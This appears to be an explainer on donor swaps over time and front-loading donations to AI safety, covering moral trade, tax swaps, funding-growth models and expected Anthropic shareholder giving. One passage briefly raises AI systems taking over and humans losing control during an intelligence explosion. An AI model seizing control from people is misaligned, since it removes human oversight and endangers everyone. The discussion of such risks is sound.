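# Donor swaps and front-loaded giving: AI safety donations now in exchange for later donations to other causes

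## What a donation swap over time is

A donation swap is an agreement in which two donors each give to a charity the other has chosen. In a swap over time, one donor gives now and the other gives later. This appeals to some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence, because they believe money for AI safety (work to keep AI systems from causing catastrophes) will do much more good in the next few years than afterwards. Donors to causes such as global health or animal welfare often expect to find good uses for money for decades.

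Adrian Spierling described the basic case in a question on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to do the most good with their money and time. In Spierling's example, Alice thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks) will probably arrive within five years and lead to an existential catastrophe, and that AI safety is the best use of money right now. Bob thinks AGI is far away, sees little point in AI safety donations, and considers global health the best use of money now and for decades to come. They agree that Bob will give to AI safety until, say, 2030. If no existential catastrophe has occurred by then, Alice will give to global health until she has given more than Bob did, plus interest.

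### The parts of the agreement

The swap needs two donors who disagree. Alice and Bob disagree mostly about AI timelines, or when AI able to transform or endanger the world will arrive. Donors who agree about timelines could also swap if they disagree about causes, for example if one cares more about caged hens than about human extinction. In either case, the donors must also disagree about when their money is most useful, because the benefit of a swap over time comes from that difference.

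Bob is the early payer, the donor who prefers another cause but gives to AI safety now. He cannot get his money back once the charity has it. Alice is the later payer, who wants AI safety funded now and commits to give to Bob's cause later. The exchange ratio, written *k*, is the number of inflation-adjusted dollars given later for each dollar given now. If Bob gives $10,000 in 2026 and Alice owes $15,000 in 2031, measured in 2026 dollars, *k* is 1.5. With prices rising at 3% a year, she would have to give about $17,400 in cash. In Spierling's description, Alice gives more than Bob's total plus interest, so *k* is above 1 as long as the interest at least keeps up with inflation. The donors choose the exact ratio.

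Alice's promise also applies only if humanity survives. This is partly unavoidable, since nobody can collect a debt after human extinction. But the condition also explains why both donors can like the same terms. The promise looks cheap to Alice, who thinks she will probably never have to pay, and valuable to Bob, who thinks she almost certainly will.

The condition does not depend on which of them was right, though. If AGI arrives in 2029 and turns out to be safe, Alice was right about the date but still owes the money, even if Bob's donations helped make AGI safe. The example also does not cover a world in which AI has wrecked the economy without killing anyone, or one in which Alice is alive but penniless. Signed agreements have to deal with such cases. The terms of the later gift are loose as well. Alice gives "until" she has passed Bob's total, so she can pay in instalments and has no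 final date.

Alice could instead borrow from a bank and donate the loan. She might do this if she were certain of catastrophe. But if she thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI comes slowly or changes little, she faces a 20% risk of owing a bank money she has already given away. If she dislikes that risk, she cannot safely donate the whole loan. Bob might allow her more time than a bank would in a bad year, but he would then carry the risk that the bank would have carried. The swap is therefore better than a loan only if Bob accepts softer terms than a bank would, or if Alice cannot get a loan.

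### Moral trade

The philosopher Toby Ord extended the idea of trade between people with different tastes to people with different ethics. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In his opening example, Victoria, a vegetarian, starts giving 1% of her income to fight global poverty, and in return Paul, who cares about poverty but not about animals, stops eating meat. Each makes a small personal sacrifice for a larger moral gain. Ord calls a moral trade pure if both sides regard the result as morally better, as Victoria and Paul do. He calls other cases mixed, such as one where Victoria pays someone to become a vegetarian and that person gains only the money.

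His test for a good trade compares everything the two people could do, separately or together, with the default, which is what they would do without a deal. Each option gets two scores, one by each person's moral view, and is worth agreeing to only if it beats the default on both. Some of those options are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option is better by one view without being worse by the other. There may be several, and the test doesn't determine which one to choose. Alice would like the option with the lowest *k* that Bob will accept, and Bob would like the highest that she will, so they have to bargain. The test doesn't assess whether either view is correct, so a trade can pass it and still make the world worse according to a third person's view, or the correct moral view if there is one.

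By default, Alice and Bob each give to their own cause on their own schedule. Both have to prefer the swap to that default, and approving of where the new money goes is not enough. Bob has to prefer Alice's later gift, discounted for the chance that it never comes, to the global health donation he gives up today.

It isn't clear that Alice and Bob's swap is a moral trade. In Spierling's account, they may share every moral value and disagree only about a forecast. Under a strict reading of Ord's definition, that makes it an ordinary trade, like one between people who buy and sell a share because they expect different prices. It resembles a bet with global health as the stake. A swap between Alice and an animal welfare donor who shares her timeline would clearly fit the definition. The difference has a practical side. Events by 2030 may well show that Bob was wrong about AGI, but they won't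 settle how much hens matter.

The closest example in Ord's paper to a swap over time is two people who could achieve more by working together on Sunday afternoons, though each thinks the other's project is less valuable. If they can meet every week, they can alternate between the projects. Someone who feels cheated can stop, having lost only one Sunday. In a donation swap over time, Bob gives for years before Alice's first payment is due, so he could lose much more.

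That bears on the lack of trust that Ord regards as the major practical obstacle to moral trade. He distinguishes factual trust, which is confidence that the other party will do what they promised, from counterfactual trust, which is confidence that they would not have done it without the agreement. The latter is harder to check because people are often unsure themselves what they would have done.

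### Swaps for tax reasons

Most donation swaps that people have publicly sought or arranged are simpler and have nothing to do with timelines. Tax relief on a donation often depends on where the charity is registered. For example, gifts to a US charity with 501(c)(3) status can be deductible in the United States, but a donor in another country may get no relief for them. That donor can save money by swapping donations with an American.

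Four volunteers built a website around this idea. *Announcing the EA donation swap system*, by Low, Spoor, Lallu and colleagues, gives an example. Inger in Norway wants to give $5,000 to the Good Food Institute, but donations to it are deductible in the United States and not in Norway. Robert in the United States wants to give $5,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, where donations are deductible in both countries. If Inger gives to the Against Malaria Foundation and Robert gives to the Good Food Institute, each charity receives what it would have received anyway, and both donors get a deduction. Ord would not count this as moral trade, because the gain comes from differences between two tax codes. He excludes exchanges that rest on the parties having different resources, such as two charity directors trading a car for a website redesign.

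EA Christchurch ran the system, which was open by November 2018 and covered donors in 15 countries. Rethink Charity let the group use the EA Hub, a community website. To estimate the need, the team used a 2018 survey of effective altruists, excluding the very largest donors and everyone in six countries with many tax-deductible options. The remaining respondents had given about $2 million in 2017. The team assumed that half of this received no tax relief and that relief averages 40%, which put the loss at $400,000 a year. They thought this figure was too low because many interested donors would not have taken the survey.

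The system was still matching donors in September 2020 but later closed. A comment on the announcement said it had seen very little use over a couple of years, but did not say why. One weakness from the start was that Robert gains nothing from a swap. He could have deducted his malaria donation anyway, and by swapping he takes on the risk that Inger does not pay. When a reader pointed this out, Low and colleagues answered that most swaps would benefit only one side and that they had chosen equal sums for simplicity. There may also have been little demand. When Arthur D asked in *Arthur D's quick takes* whether any such mechanism existed, a commenter replied that the old one had shut seven months earlier, which would be about May 2024. The commenter added that most charities in the movement could probably take tax-advantaged gifts already. Both problems would hurt a matching service, which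 needs people who want a match and others who have a reason to offer one. *The EA Hub is retiring* (2024) then set 6 October 2024 as the last day of the site that had hosted the system.

Donors have continued to arrange swaps by posting on the forum. Mitchell Laughlin, an Australian taxpayer, began doing so before the website closed. In *Mitchell Laughlin's quick takes*, he sought a partner for gifts of about AU$5,500 to each of three charities during 2024, and reported that he had organised the swap. In *Donation swap with me please?*, Laughlin (2025) asked again, this time for about AU$27,000 to an animal welfare fund, and soon noted that the swap seemed to be covered. In *Donation swap before June 30?*, Grundy (2026) sought a partner in June 2026 for AU$6,500 to the same fund.

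A few of these requests involve AI safety. In *Donation swap with me please?*, which reuses Laughlin's title, a Canadian taxpayer offers CA$7,000 in exchange for an equivalent gift to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in the United States. In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, Bailey wanted $2,000 to go to MIRI and $1,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, and found a way round Robert's problem. He expected tax relief of about a third, so he offered to give up to $4,500 to the other donor's charity, which would cost him about $3,000 after the relief. That charity would get up to 50% more than if the other donor had given to it directly. Bailey says he had already completed a larger swap of this kind. All of these are same-time swaps, in which both donors give at the same time or within a year or so of each other, and none depends on when AI safety donations are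 most valuable.

### Front-loading without a partner

A donor who wants AI safety money to arrive sooner can also act alone by front-loading, which means giving money in the near term that they would otherwise have given in later years. In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, who usually gives half of his income, considered donating from savings as well because he expected employees of the AI company Anthropic to donate heavily within a few years (Kaufman, 2025, *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*). Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* credits his post with starting a wider conversation among effective altruists. In a May 2026 post, available in audio from the EA Forum Podcast (2026), he gave the speed of AI development as a reason to donate now. His household was giving a larger fraction of its income than before, but a much smaller sum,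 because he had left a big technology company for a non-profit.

Paying into a donor-advised fund (DAF) is often not front-loading, because AI safety groups can't spend the money until the donor recommends a grant to them. A DAF is an account at a US charity. The donor gives up the money, takes the tax deduction, and recommends grants later. One commenter on the post *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* had put a decent part of their wealth into a DAF and regretted it a year later, because they had come to think the best opportunities were not 501(c)(3) charities.

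This example uses invented figures to compare front-loading, a same-time swap and a swap over time. Suppose Alice has $10,000 to give in 2026 and will have another $15,000 to give in 2031, including $5,000 she already has in savings. Bob has $10,000 to give in 2026 and nothing in 2031. All sums are in 2026 dollars, and the example ignores investment returns and assumes no catastrophe occurs.

| Arrangement | AI safety, 2026 | Global health, 2026 | AI safety, 2031 | Global health, 2031 |
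|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | $10,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $0 |
| Alice front-loads her savings | $15,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Same-time swap of $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $0 |
| Swap over time, *k* = 1.5 | $20,000 | $0 | $0 | $15,000 |

The same-time swap doesn't change how much each cause receives or when, so the only possible gain is a tax benefit to the donors. Front-loading lets Alice give earlier, but only from money she already has. The swap over time lets her direct $10,000 to AI safety in 2026 and repay it from income she has not yet earned, while global health receives nothing in 2026 and a larger sum five years later. If Alice also front-loads, she cannot use the savings she gives away today to cover what she owes Bob in 2031.

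The risks also differ. Donors who arranged early tax swaps through a shared spreadsheet worried that strangers would not pay. Ordinary escrow would not help, because each donor has to make the gift personally to claim the deduction. One suggestion was to give in steps of $1,000 and send a receipt after each, which would cap anyone's loss at $1,000. Bob cannot protect himself this way, because he gives the full $10,000 before Alice gives anything.

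## Why a dollar for AI safety may do more now than later

Alice will promise to give back more than Bob gives only if she thinks AI safety money does more good in 2026 than in 2031. Donors often have a reason to wait, because savings earn a return and a larger gift later may do more good. In *When should an effective altruist donate*, the philosopher William MacAskill described the options: give as soon as possible, save and give more later, or borrow to give more now. Giving or borrowing now makes sense if the good a dollar can do falls faster than the dollar would grow if invested.

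People urge early giving to AI safety for several reasons. They expect much more money to arrive soon, so later donations would fund worse projects. Organisations and influence over policy take years to build. And if transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world) arrives within a few years, donors have little time left to spend their money. Someone who expects it in 2060 can reject that last reason and still accept the others.

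### Later money makes each dollar count for less

A charity tends to fund its best options first, so within a single year each extra dollar usually does a little less than the one before. To show how much this could matter, Kaufman imagines in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that other people will give $1 million to his preferred charity this year and $10 million next year. He has $200,000 and can give it all now or half in each year.

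| Kaufman's choice | Charity's total this year | Charity's total next year |
|---|---|---|
| All $200,000 this year | $1.2 million | $10 million |
| $100,000 in each year | $1.1 million | $10.1 million |

The charity gets half of the money this year in both cases, so Kaufman is only deciding when to give the other $100,000. Giving it now would raise this year's total from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, or 9%, while waiting would raise next year's total from $10 million to $10.1 million, or 1%.

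Comparing percentages makes sense if a 1% rise in funding does the same amount of good whatever the total, as it does under a logarithmic value function. If *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the totals for the two years, the good done is then ln *F*₁ + ln *F*₂. The disputed $100,000 does almost nine times as much good if Kaufman gives it this year, when it adds ln(1.2/1.1), or 0.087, as it does if he gives it next year, when it adds ln(10.1/10), or 0.010.

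The same function shows when a donor should wait. An extra dollar does 1/*F* units of good in a year with total funding *F*. If the donor invests the dollar at a return *r*, they will have 1 + *r* dollars next year, each doing 1/*F*₂ units of good. Waiting is better only if

(1 + *r*)/*F*₂ > 1/*F*₁, or equivalently 1 + *r* > *F*₂/*F*₁.

The investment has to grow faster than total funding. In Kaufman's example, the $100,000 would have to grow to about $909,000 within a year.

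*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and what they expect to give in 2026. For the funders with figures for both years, the total rises from about $540 million to about $1.8 billion. Some of the figures are guesses and some money is counted twice, but the total seems to have roughly tripled. Under the logarithmic function, someone who held money back in 2025 would have had to triple it to do as much good with it in 2026. That probably overstates the growth needed, because several of the large 2026 grants pay for more than one year of work.

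The relevant total also includes only money for the kind of work the donor wants to fund. One commenter on Kaufman's post pointed out that new money from Anthropic employees would probably not help Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, but could well go to research on the inner workings of AI models. A donor who supports Pause AI may therefore see no growth in *F*, and would then not have this reason to give early.

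Vasco Grilo, another commenter, doubted that large differences between years could last. He wrote that the biggest funders would ideally move money from years when an extra dollar does the least to years when it does the most, until no significant difference remained. They might have misjudged how much Anthropic employees would give, but he would have been a bit surprised if that error had made the value of an extra dollar fall significantly between 2025 and 2026.

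Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest of those funders, has since increased its spending. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its two main reasons for the urgency are that transformative AI may come sooner than experts had thought and that new donors may soon arrive. A funder that had already balanced its spending across years would not have tripled it without learning something new, so Grilo's balance probably did not hold in December 2025.

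But his point is stronger now. Every dollar a large funder brings forward raises *F*₁ and reduces the advantage of giving early. A small donor in late 2026 therefore gains less by giving early than Kaufman did a year before, unless the money expected in later years has grown just as much.

### Returns on AI shares

Some donors expect their shares in AI companies to gain value faster than AI safety funding grows. In the Forethought podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss why a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect returns of plausibly 10 to 100 times the original investment. If total funding grew only threefold over the same period, waiting would be much better under the logarithmic function.

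Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, replies that the future donors who believe in transformative AI already own AI shares, so their donations will grow along with everyone else's investments. In her simple model, a donor's impact is their share of all philanthropic funding. A donor with $1 billion might provide half of this year's funding. If the donor instead invests the money until it has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that she imagines future donors giving will have grown tenfold too, to $1 trillion, and the donor's $10 billion will be about 1% of the total. For small gifts, her model gives nearly the same answers as the logarithmic model.

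Her reply leads to a surprisingly strong result. Suppose that next year's funding has two parts. One is a fixed sum *B*. The other comes from donors who will sell AI shares that are worth *A* today. If AI shares multiply in value by *R*, next year's total is *B* + *AR*, and the condition for waiting becomes

*R*(*F*₁ − *A*) > *B*.

If *A* is half of this year's funding and *B* equals this year's funding, AI shares must more than double for waiting to be better. If *A* is at least as large as this year's funding, the left side is zero or negative, so no return is high enough. A rise in AI shares makes both the waiting donor and the other donors richer, and the other donors' gifts reduce the value of an extra dollar by at least enough to cancel the waiting donor's gain.

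A donor could escape this by earning higher investment returns than those other donors. *Most Anthropic equity that will ever be used for longtermist* argues for moving most philanthropic money out of Anthropic shares, because other AI investments can return more if the investor borrows to buy them. Its second reason is the dilution that Carol N describes. When Anthropic does better than other AI investments, donors who focus on the long-term future have more money, so an extra dollar does less. The writer considers the first reason about five times as important, though some collaborators dispute that. A donor who borrows to invest would also have to accept a serious chance of losing the whole donation.

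### Organisations need time to grow

In a comment on his post, Kaufman explained that his argument was more about smoother funding, which projects can usually put to better use, than about the falling value of extra dollars. He thinks a charity that receives $1.2 million and then $10 million can do much more than one that receives $1.1 million and then $10.1 million.

Suppose an AI safety charity can at most triple its budget from one year to the next without wasting money. If it spends $1.1 million this year, it can use $3.3 million next year. If it spends $1.2 million, it can use $3.6 million. If donors offer $10 million next year, another $100,000 then would achieve nothing, while the same gift this year would let the charity put $300,000 more to good use next year. This argument requires a charity that could grow this year if it had more money, but it doesn't require a logarithmic function.

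Kaufman had learned from running a biosecurity project how long growth takes. He also regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

The LessWrong essay on selling frontier lab equity goes further, urging shareholders of frontier labs (the companies that build the most advanced AI) to sell most of the shares they mean to donate for AI safety and give the money away now. It argues that successful organisations often grow exponentially and that the researchers they train can train others, so an early donation may compound faster than the shares. The essay acknowledges that it is one-sided and expresses only some confidence in its conclusion. Whether a donation outgrows the shares also depends on which organisations the donor picks, since many new projects never grow.

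Grantmakers made similar arguments in 2026. Coefficient Giving states that organisations need time to hire and plan, so resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, from August 2026, describes a shortage of organisations that can use large sums. The new fund will mostly make grants below $150,000, because whether a pilot project happens often depends on a first $25,000. The post also cites Nan Ransohoff's view that the next 12 to 18 months will have an outsized effect on whether the field grows large enough in time. The fund expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing, and relies on a few great successes to justify the rest. It had a seed grant of about $1 million and was asking for donations, so it had an obvious interest in arguing for early money.

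However, one commenter on the LessWrong essay thought excessive caution and a failure to build up grantmaking were holding back some large funders, rather than a lack of money. The commenter thought these funders could already spend ten times as much without running short of cash, and saw no special reason why either problem should improve within one or two years. If neither does, the coming money will reach projects slowly and a later dollar will keep more of its value.

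Coefficient Giving says it is short of grantmakers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, one of its grantmakers writes that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire this money would usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter who had evaluated grants for another funder found this puzzling and named five organisations that could use an extra $10 million.

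The reply from Coefficient Giving is useful for a small donor, because it explains why a good group can still be short of money:

- The group may want a wider range of funders, and money from elsewhere is scarcer.
- Extra spending might do some good but fall below Coefficient Giving's bar for return on investment.
- The group may have become able to use more money since its last grant, and staff can't check every such claim every few months.
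- Its request for more money may be waiting in a queue.

If staff haven't had time to check a group's claim or reach its request, a donor who knows the group well can fund work that Coefficient Giving might otherwise have funded. If the group wants a wider range of funders, a small donor can help in a way that Coefficient Giving can't, even by hiring more staff. But if the work falls below the bar, the donor is paying for work that the largest funder considers worthwhile but not good enough to fund. The bar remains high even after the rise in spending, and Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones. It names staff time as the main limit on its growth, even though it has shortened its reviews so much that it approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

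Other funders and posts describe different shortages. According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. In *Closing the LTFF*, the head of the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that more hours of evaluation would solve the biggest problem. He thought the community's ability to notice important considerations that others have underrated mattered more.

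Early money can ease some of these shortages. One commenter on the LessWrong essay had given up AI safety work outside the frontier labs because of the pay, and thought higher salaries would attract talent. Another objected that one high salary could support dozens of frugal people, and recalled a six-month training grant of £10,000 that led to unusually well-received research. Either use of money could bring in people sooner, but they would need time to become experienced grantmakers or founders, and extra donations to an organisation that can't find staff will mostly go unspent. The growth argument is therefore strongest for small, new projects that lack money, and weaker for established groups that Coefficient Giving already wants to expand.

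### Policy work and the value of waiting to learn

According to the LessWrong essay, early money matters most in policy. The essay estimated that AI safety advocates were spending roughly $10 million a year to influence US policy when it appeared. Major figures in the AI industry had by then announced plans to spend more than $100 million against regulation. Advocates need years to build relationships with policymakers and a reputation for reliable advice. An AI accident could suddenly make new laws possible, and politicians would then turn to people they already knew.

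Small early laws can also make larger ones easier to pass. The essay cites the limited US Civil Rights Act of 1957, which set precedents for the far stronger acts of 1964 and 1965. But this example is little evidence of how often this happens, since many modest laws don't lead to stronger ones.

The essay also predicts that a dollar will buy less influence later. If AI companies' shares soar, opponents of regulation will also have more to spend. And once voters choose candidates partly for their views on AI, politicians will follow public opinion more closely and donations will matter less. That might help AI safety if the public wants regulation, but it would still lower the value of a dollar saved for later. However, uncertainty about when an accident might happen supports steady funding over many years more than spending everything at once.

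Donors may also change their minds about what to fund. The commenter who regretted using a donor-advised fund did, and argued against early giving in general because donors will be noticeably wiser in a year and may wish they had their money back.

A calculation in the same discussion, with made-up figures, shows how to allow for this. A donor values $1 now for their favourite project, X, as much as $1.70 for X in a year. By then the donor might have found something much better than X, so $1.70 that must go to X is worth as much as $1.40 that can go anywhere. The donor should wait if they expect a return above 40%. Without the chance to learn, they would need to expect a return above 70%.

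With these figures, learning changes the decision only for a donor who expects a return between 40% and 70%. It lowers the required growth multiple by about 18%, whatever that multiple is. In Kaufman's example, the investment would have to grow about 7.5-fold instead of ninefold, so he would still give now. The reduction would be much larger for a donor who thinks their favourite project is likely to change completely within a year.

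Other commenters replied that donors learn what works partly from the results of earlier grants, so grants made now help everyone who gives later. One suggested that unsure donors should fund projects that would answer their questions. Another noted that a donor will always know more next year, so the argument alone would justify waiting until it was too late. The commenter who had raised the objection agreed that it did not outweigh the reasons for giving early.

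Alice would face the same loss in a swap. She has to choose an AI safety charity for Bob's money in 2026, and she will still owe him in 2031 even if she later decides it was the wrong one.

### Short timelines

If transformative AI arrives in 2029 and goes badly, money a donor planned to give in 2031 will come too late. Kaufman's giving has followed this reasoning. In *Donating 80% while it still counts*, he reports that his household drew on savings to give 81% of its income in 2025, instead of its usual half. He now thinks they should also stop paying into their retirement accounts, because he expects savings to improve their later lives only if the future turns out basically normal, which he considers increasingly unlikely.

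According to the LessWrong essay, AI company shares should do especially well in futures where AI advances quickly, but in those futures donors will probably regret not having spent more earlier. In slower futures, donors will have more time to use their money, but the shares will probably have done less well.

An average return can therefore mislead. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fast and a slow future are equally likely. In the fast one, shares rise tenfold, but a donated dollar does a twentieth as much good as it does today. In the slow one, shares rise by half and a donated dollar does 80% as much good. On average, a dollar invested now grows to $5.75. But compared with a dollar donated today, a dollar invested now and donated later does half as much good in the fast future and 1.2 times as much in the slow one. The average is 0.85 times as much, so the donor does more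 good by giving now.

MacAskill and Davidson disagree that money loses so much of its value if AI advances quickly. They argue in the Forethought podcast that donors shouldn't treat AGI as a hard deadline and should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly make AI more capable. As Carol N describes the argument, donors could then buy the work of AI systems that fully replace human workers. In a draft she saw, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, but she thinks it should be 30–50%.

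Her main objection is that humans may have lost their influence by then. She would rather spend while people still have some control, and to her, handing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems to solve the problem sounds much like letting AI take over. A commenter on her post attributed the disagreement to different priorities. MacAskill thinks that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, so he cares more about aiming for the best of them than about preventing extinction. A donor who mainly wants to prevent extinction has less reason to save money for the period when the danger might be greatest.

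The logarithmic function can include both concerns. Let *p* be the chance that the donor can still use the money during the explosion, and let *w* be how many times as much good a 1% rise in funding does then as now. Waiting is better if *pwR* exceeds *F*₂/*F*₁. If investments rise tenfold (*R* = 10), funding rises a hundredfold (*F*₂/*F*₁ = 100) and *p* is 0.9, waiting is better only if *w* is above about 11. MacAskill may well think it is, while someone who expects humans to have lost control by then might put it below 1.

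The two sides disagree less about small donations than one might expect from the percentages. MacAskill supports funding the good opportunities available now, which he puts at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He also thinks the best spending will often be whatever helps donors give more effectively during the explosion. Carol N believes most ordinary donations to AI safety already do this.

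The weight short timelines deserve depends on forecasts, which vary widely. In May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reported that many employees of frontier AI companies increasingly expected AI to take over all AI research and development within a year or two. Coefficient Giving says transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, but it also funds work with longer timelines in mind and thinks most of its work is worth doing under those too. Kaufman's post gives odds of about 55% that by 2028 the world will have changed substantially, mainly because of AI, and about 10% that things will have gone so badly that neither he nor his readers are around. Two years earlier, he had put only about 10% on AI, war or another major event making everything hard to predict by 2026.

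Others are much less convinced. A commenter on Kaufman's first post put the chance that the AI industry was in a bubble at about 95%, although a bubble could burst without delaying transformative AI by many years. Under the later post, someone asked whether Kaufman could think of a mutually beneficial bet about timelines. A swap over time could serve the same purpose, with the money going to charity. But if more people come to share Kaufman's forecast, donors like Alice will find fewer partners who disagree with them about timelines. They will then have to look for people who share the forecast but care more about another cause.

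## How much money is expected from AI company shareholders, and when

Kaufman argues for giving early because he expects people who own shares in AI companies, especially Anthropic, to soon give far more to the causes he supports. When he made this argument in December 2025, it was unclear whether they would be able to sell those shares within a year. Anthropic has since gone public and is worth several times what it was then, but most of the promised money has not yet reached a charity.

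### Anthropic's public offering

Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired lawyers to prepare for an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells its shares on a stock exchange. One source thought the company might be ready in 2026, and another thought an offering that soon was unlikely. Recent investments had valued Anthropic at around $350 billion.

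The first source was right. Trading began on 19 November 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering had closed. Buyers paid about $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion shares, at $83 each. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), that price valued the company's existing shares at about $1.1 trillion, or about $1.5 trillion with the shares it may still have to issue, for example to employees with stock options. In early October, people had talked of a $2 trillion valuation.

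Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and fell to $87.64 over their first three days of trading. She also cites TechCrunch's estimate that, at $95 a share, charities could receive about $156 billion from a fund that Anthropic owns, employees' pledged shares, and the company's match on those pledges. At $87.64 a share, the total falls to about $144 billion. The co-founders' personal pledge, which TechCrunch left out, would add about $118 billion.

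| Source of money | Value at $87.64 a share | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $118 billion | Not binding, and they can withdraw it |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Holds the shares already, but Anthropic owns the fund and sets no date for spending |
| Employees' pledged shares | $21 billion | Depends on employees carrying out their pledges |
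| Company match | $49 billion | Anthropic has set shares aside, to follow employees' gifts |

The main AI safety funders together expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, which is less than 1% of the total in this table.

### The co-founders' pledge

The pledges from Anthropic's seven co-founders are the largest sum and the least certain. Canelakes reports that Anthropic describes them in its prospectus as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The co-founders have not decided when they will give, how much, or to whom.

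Anthropic's co-founders can give away most of their shares without losing control of the company, a concern that sometimes leads founders of other companies to hold on to theirs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, held jointly by the co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and has no financial value. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, each co-founder can sell or give away 98% of their stock before losing their vote in that share. They could therefore fulfill their pledges in full and keep that vote.

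Anthropic's seven co-founders also have some cash already. Mint reported that each planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the IPO. The plan apparently went ahead, because Anthropic (2026) reported that existing shareholders were selling 23,648,646 shares, exactly seven times as many. At $83 a share, each co-founder would have received about $280 million before fees and tax. If they gave away 80% of the combined amount, they would donate about $1.6 billion, nearly as much as the main AI safety funders expected to give in 2026.

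But there is little sign yet that AI safety will come first. The US Treasury secretary said at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The co-founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell most of their remaining shares, though they can sell some around May.

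In March 2026, Transformer estimated this pledge at $37.8 billion, assuming that each co-founder held 1.8% of a company worth $380 billion. At the IPO price, the pledge was worth $112 billion. The estimate was too low almost entirely because of the share price it used. The 1.8% seems to have been about right, since 80% of seven such stakes in a company worth $1.1 trillion is about $111 billion.

### Employees' shares and the match

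Employees are likely to give sooner. Anthropic matches the shares they pledge to charity. Early staff could pledge up to half of their equity, and the company would add three shares for each one pledged. Later staff get a one-for-one match on up to a quarter of their equity. An early employee who pledges $1 million of stock can send $4 million to charity. About half of the staff take part.

Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, pledges were worth $23 billion and matches $53 billion. This average match of about 2.3 to 1 implies that about two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher matching rate. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, compared with 5,300 by September 2026, so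 a few hundred people may decide where most of this money goes.

Some staff could sell before the IPO through a tender offer, in which buyers offer a fixed price for a private company's shares. One opened in February 2026 for up to $6 billion of stock. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that it closed in April at about $4.66 billion, or $25.91 a share. Buyers had reportedly struggled to find employees willing to sell.

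Employees who refused to sell in April gained, since by 23 November the shares were worth 3.4 times the April price. An employee who sold in April and donated the money immediately gave up the chance to give 3.4 times as much later. Under the logarithmic function, the April gift will still have done more good if funding for the employee's cause grows more than 3.4-fold before the later gift could have arrived.

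Most of the stock will become transferable some time in 2027. Eligible employees could transfer up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, and can transfer another 35% once Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. Most of the remaining restrictions end by mid-May 2027, or sooner if the company has reported its first-quarter results. The restrictions apply to gifts as well as sales, so many employees can't yet donate most of their shares.

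### The Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the IPO price, which would put the first addition at about $124.50 a share.

Anthropic has already put 846.8 million shares into the fund, so in one sense this money is further along than the co-founders' pledge. But the fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. A US private foundation must distribute at least 5% of its endowment each year, which would be about $3.7 billion for a fund of this size. An LLC doesn't have to distribute anything and can disclose less about its spending. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told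 the Associated Press that the announcement was more an intention to act in the future than an action now.

The fund also may not give much to AI safety groups, so its shares should count for little in a forecast of AI safety funding. Anthropic's examples of how the fund could be used are large donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers who lose out because of AI. Anthropic says in the same announcement that it keeps AI safety research inside the company because that work also has commercial value.

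### Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation

Coefficient Giving is also spending faster outside AI. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion, citing the prospect of "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to play an overwhelmingly dominant role.

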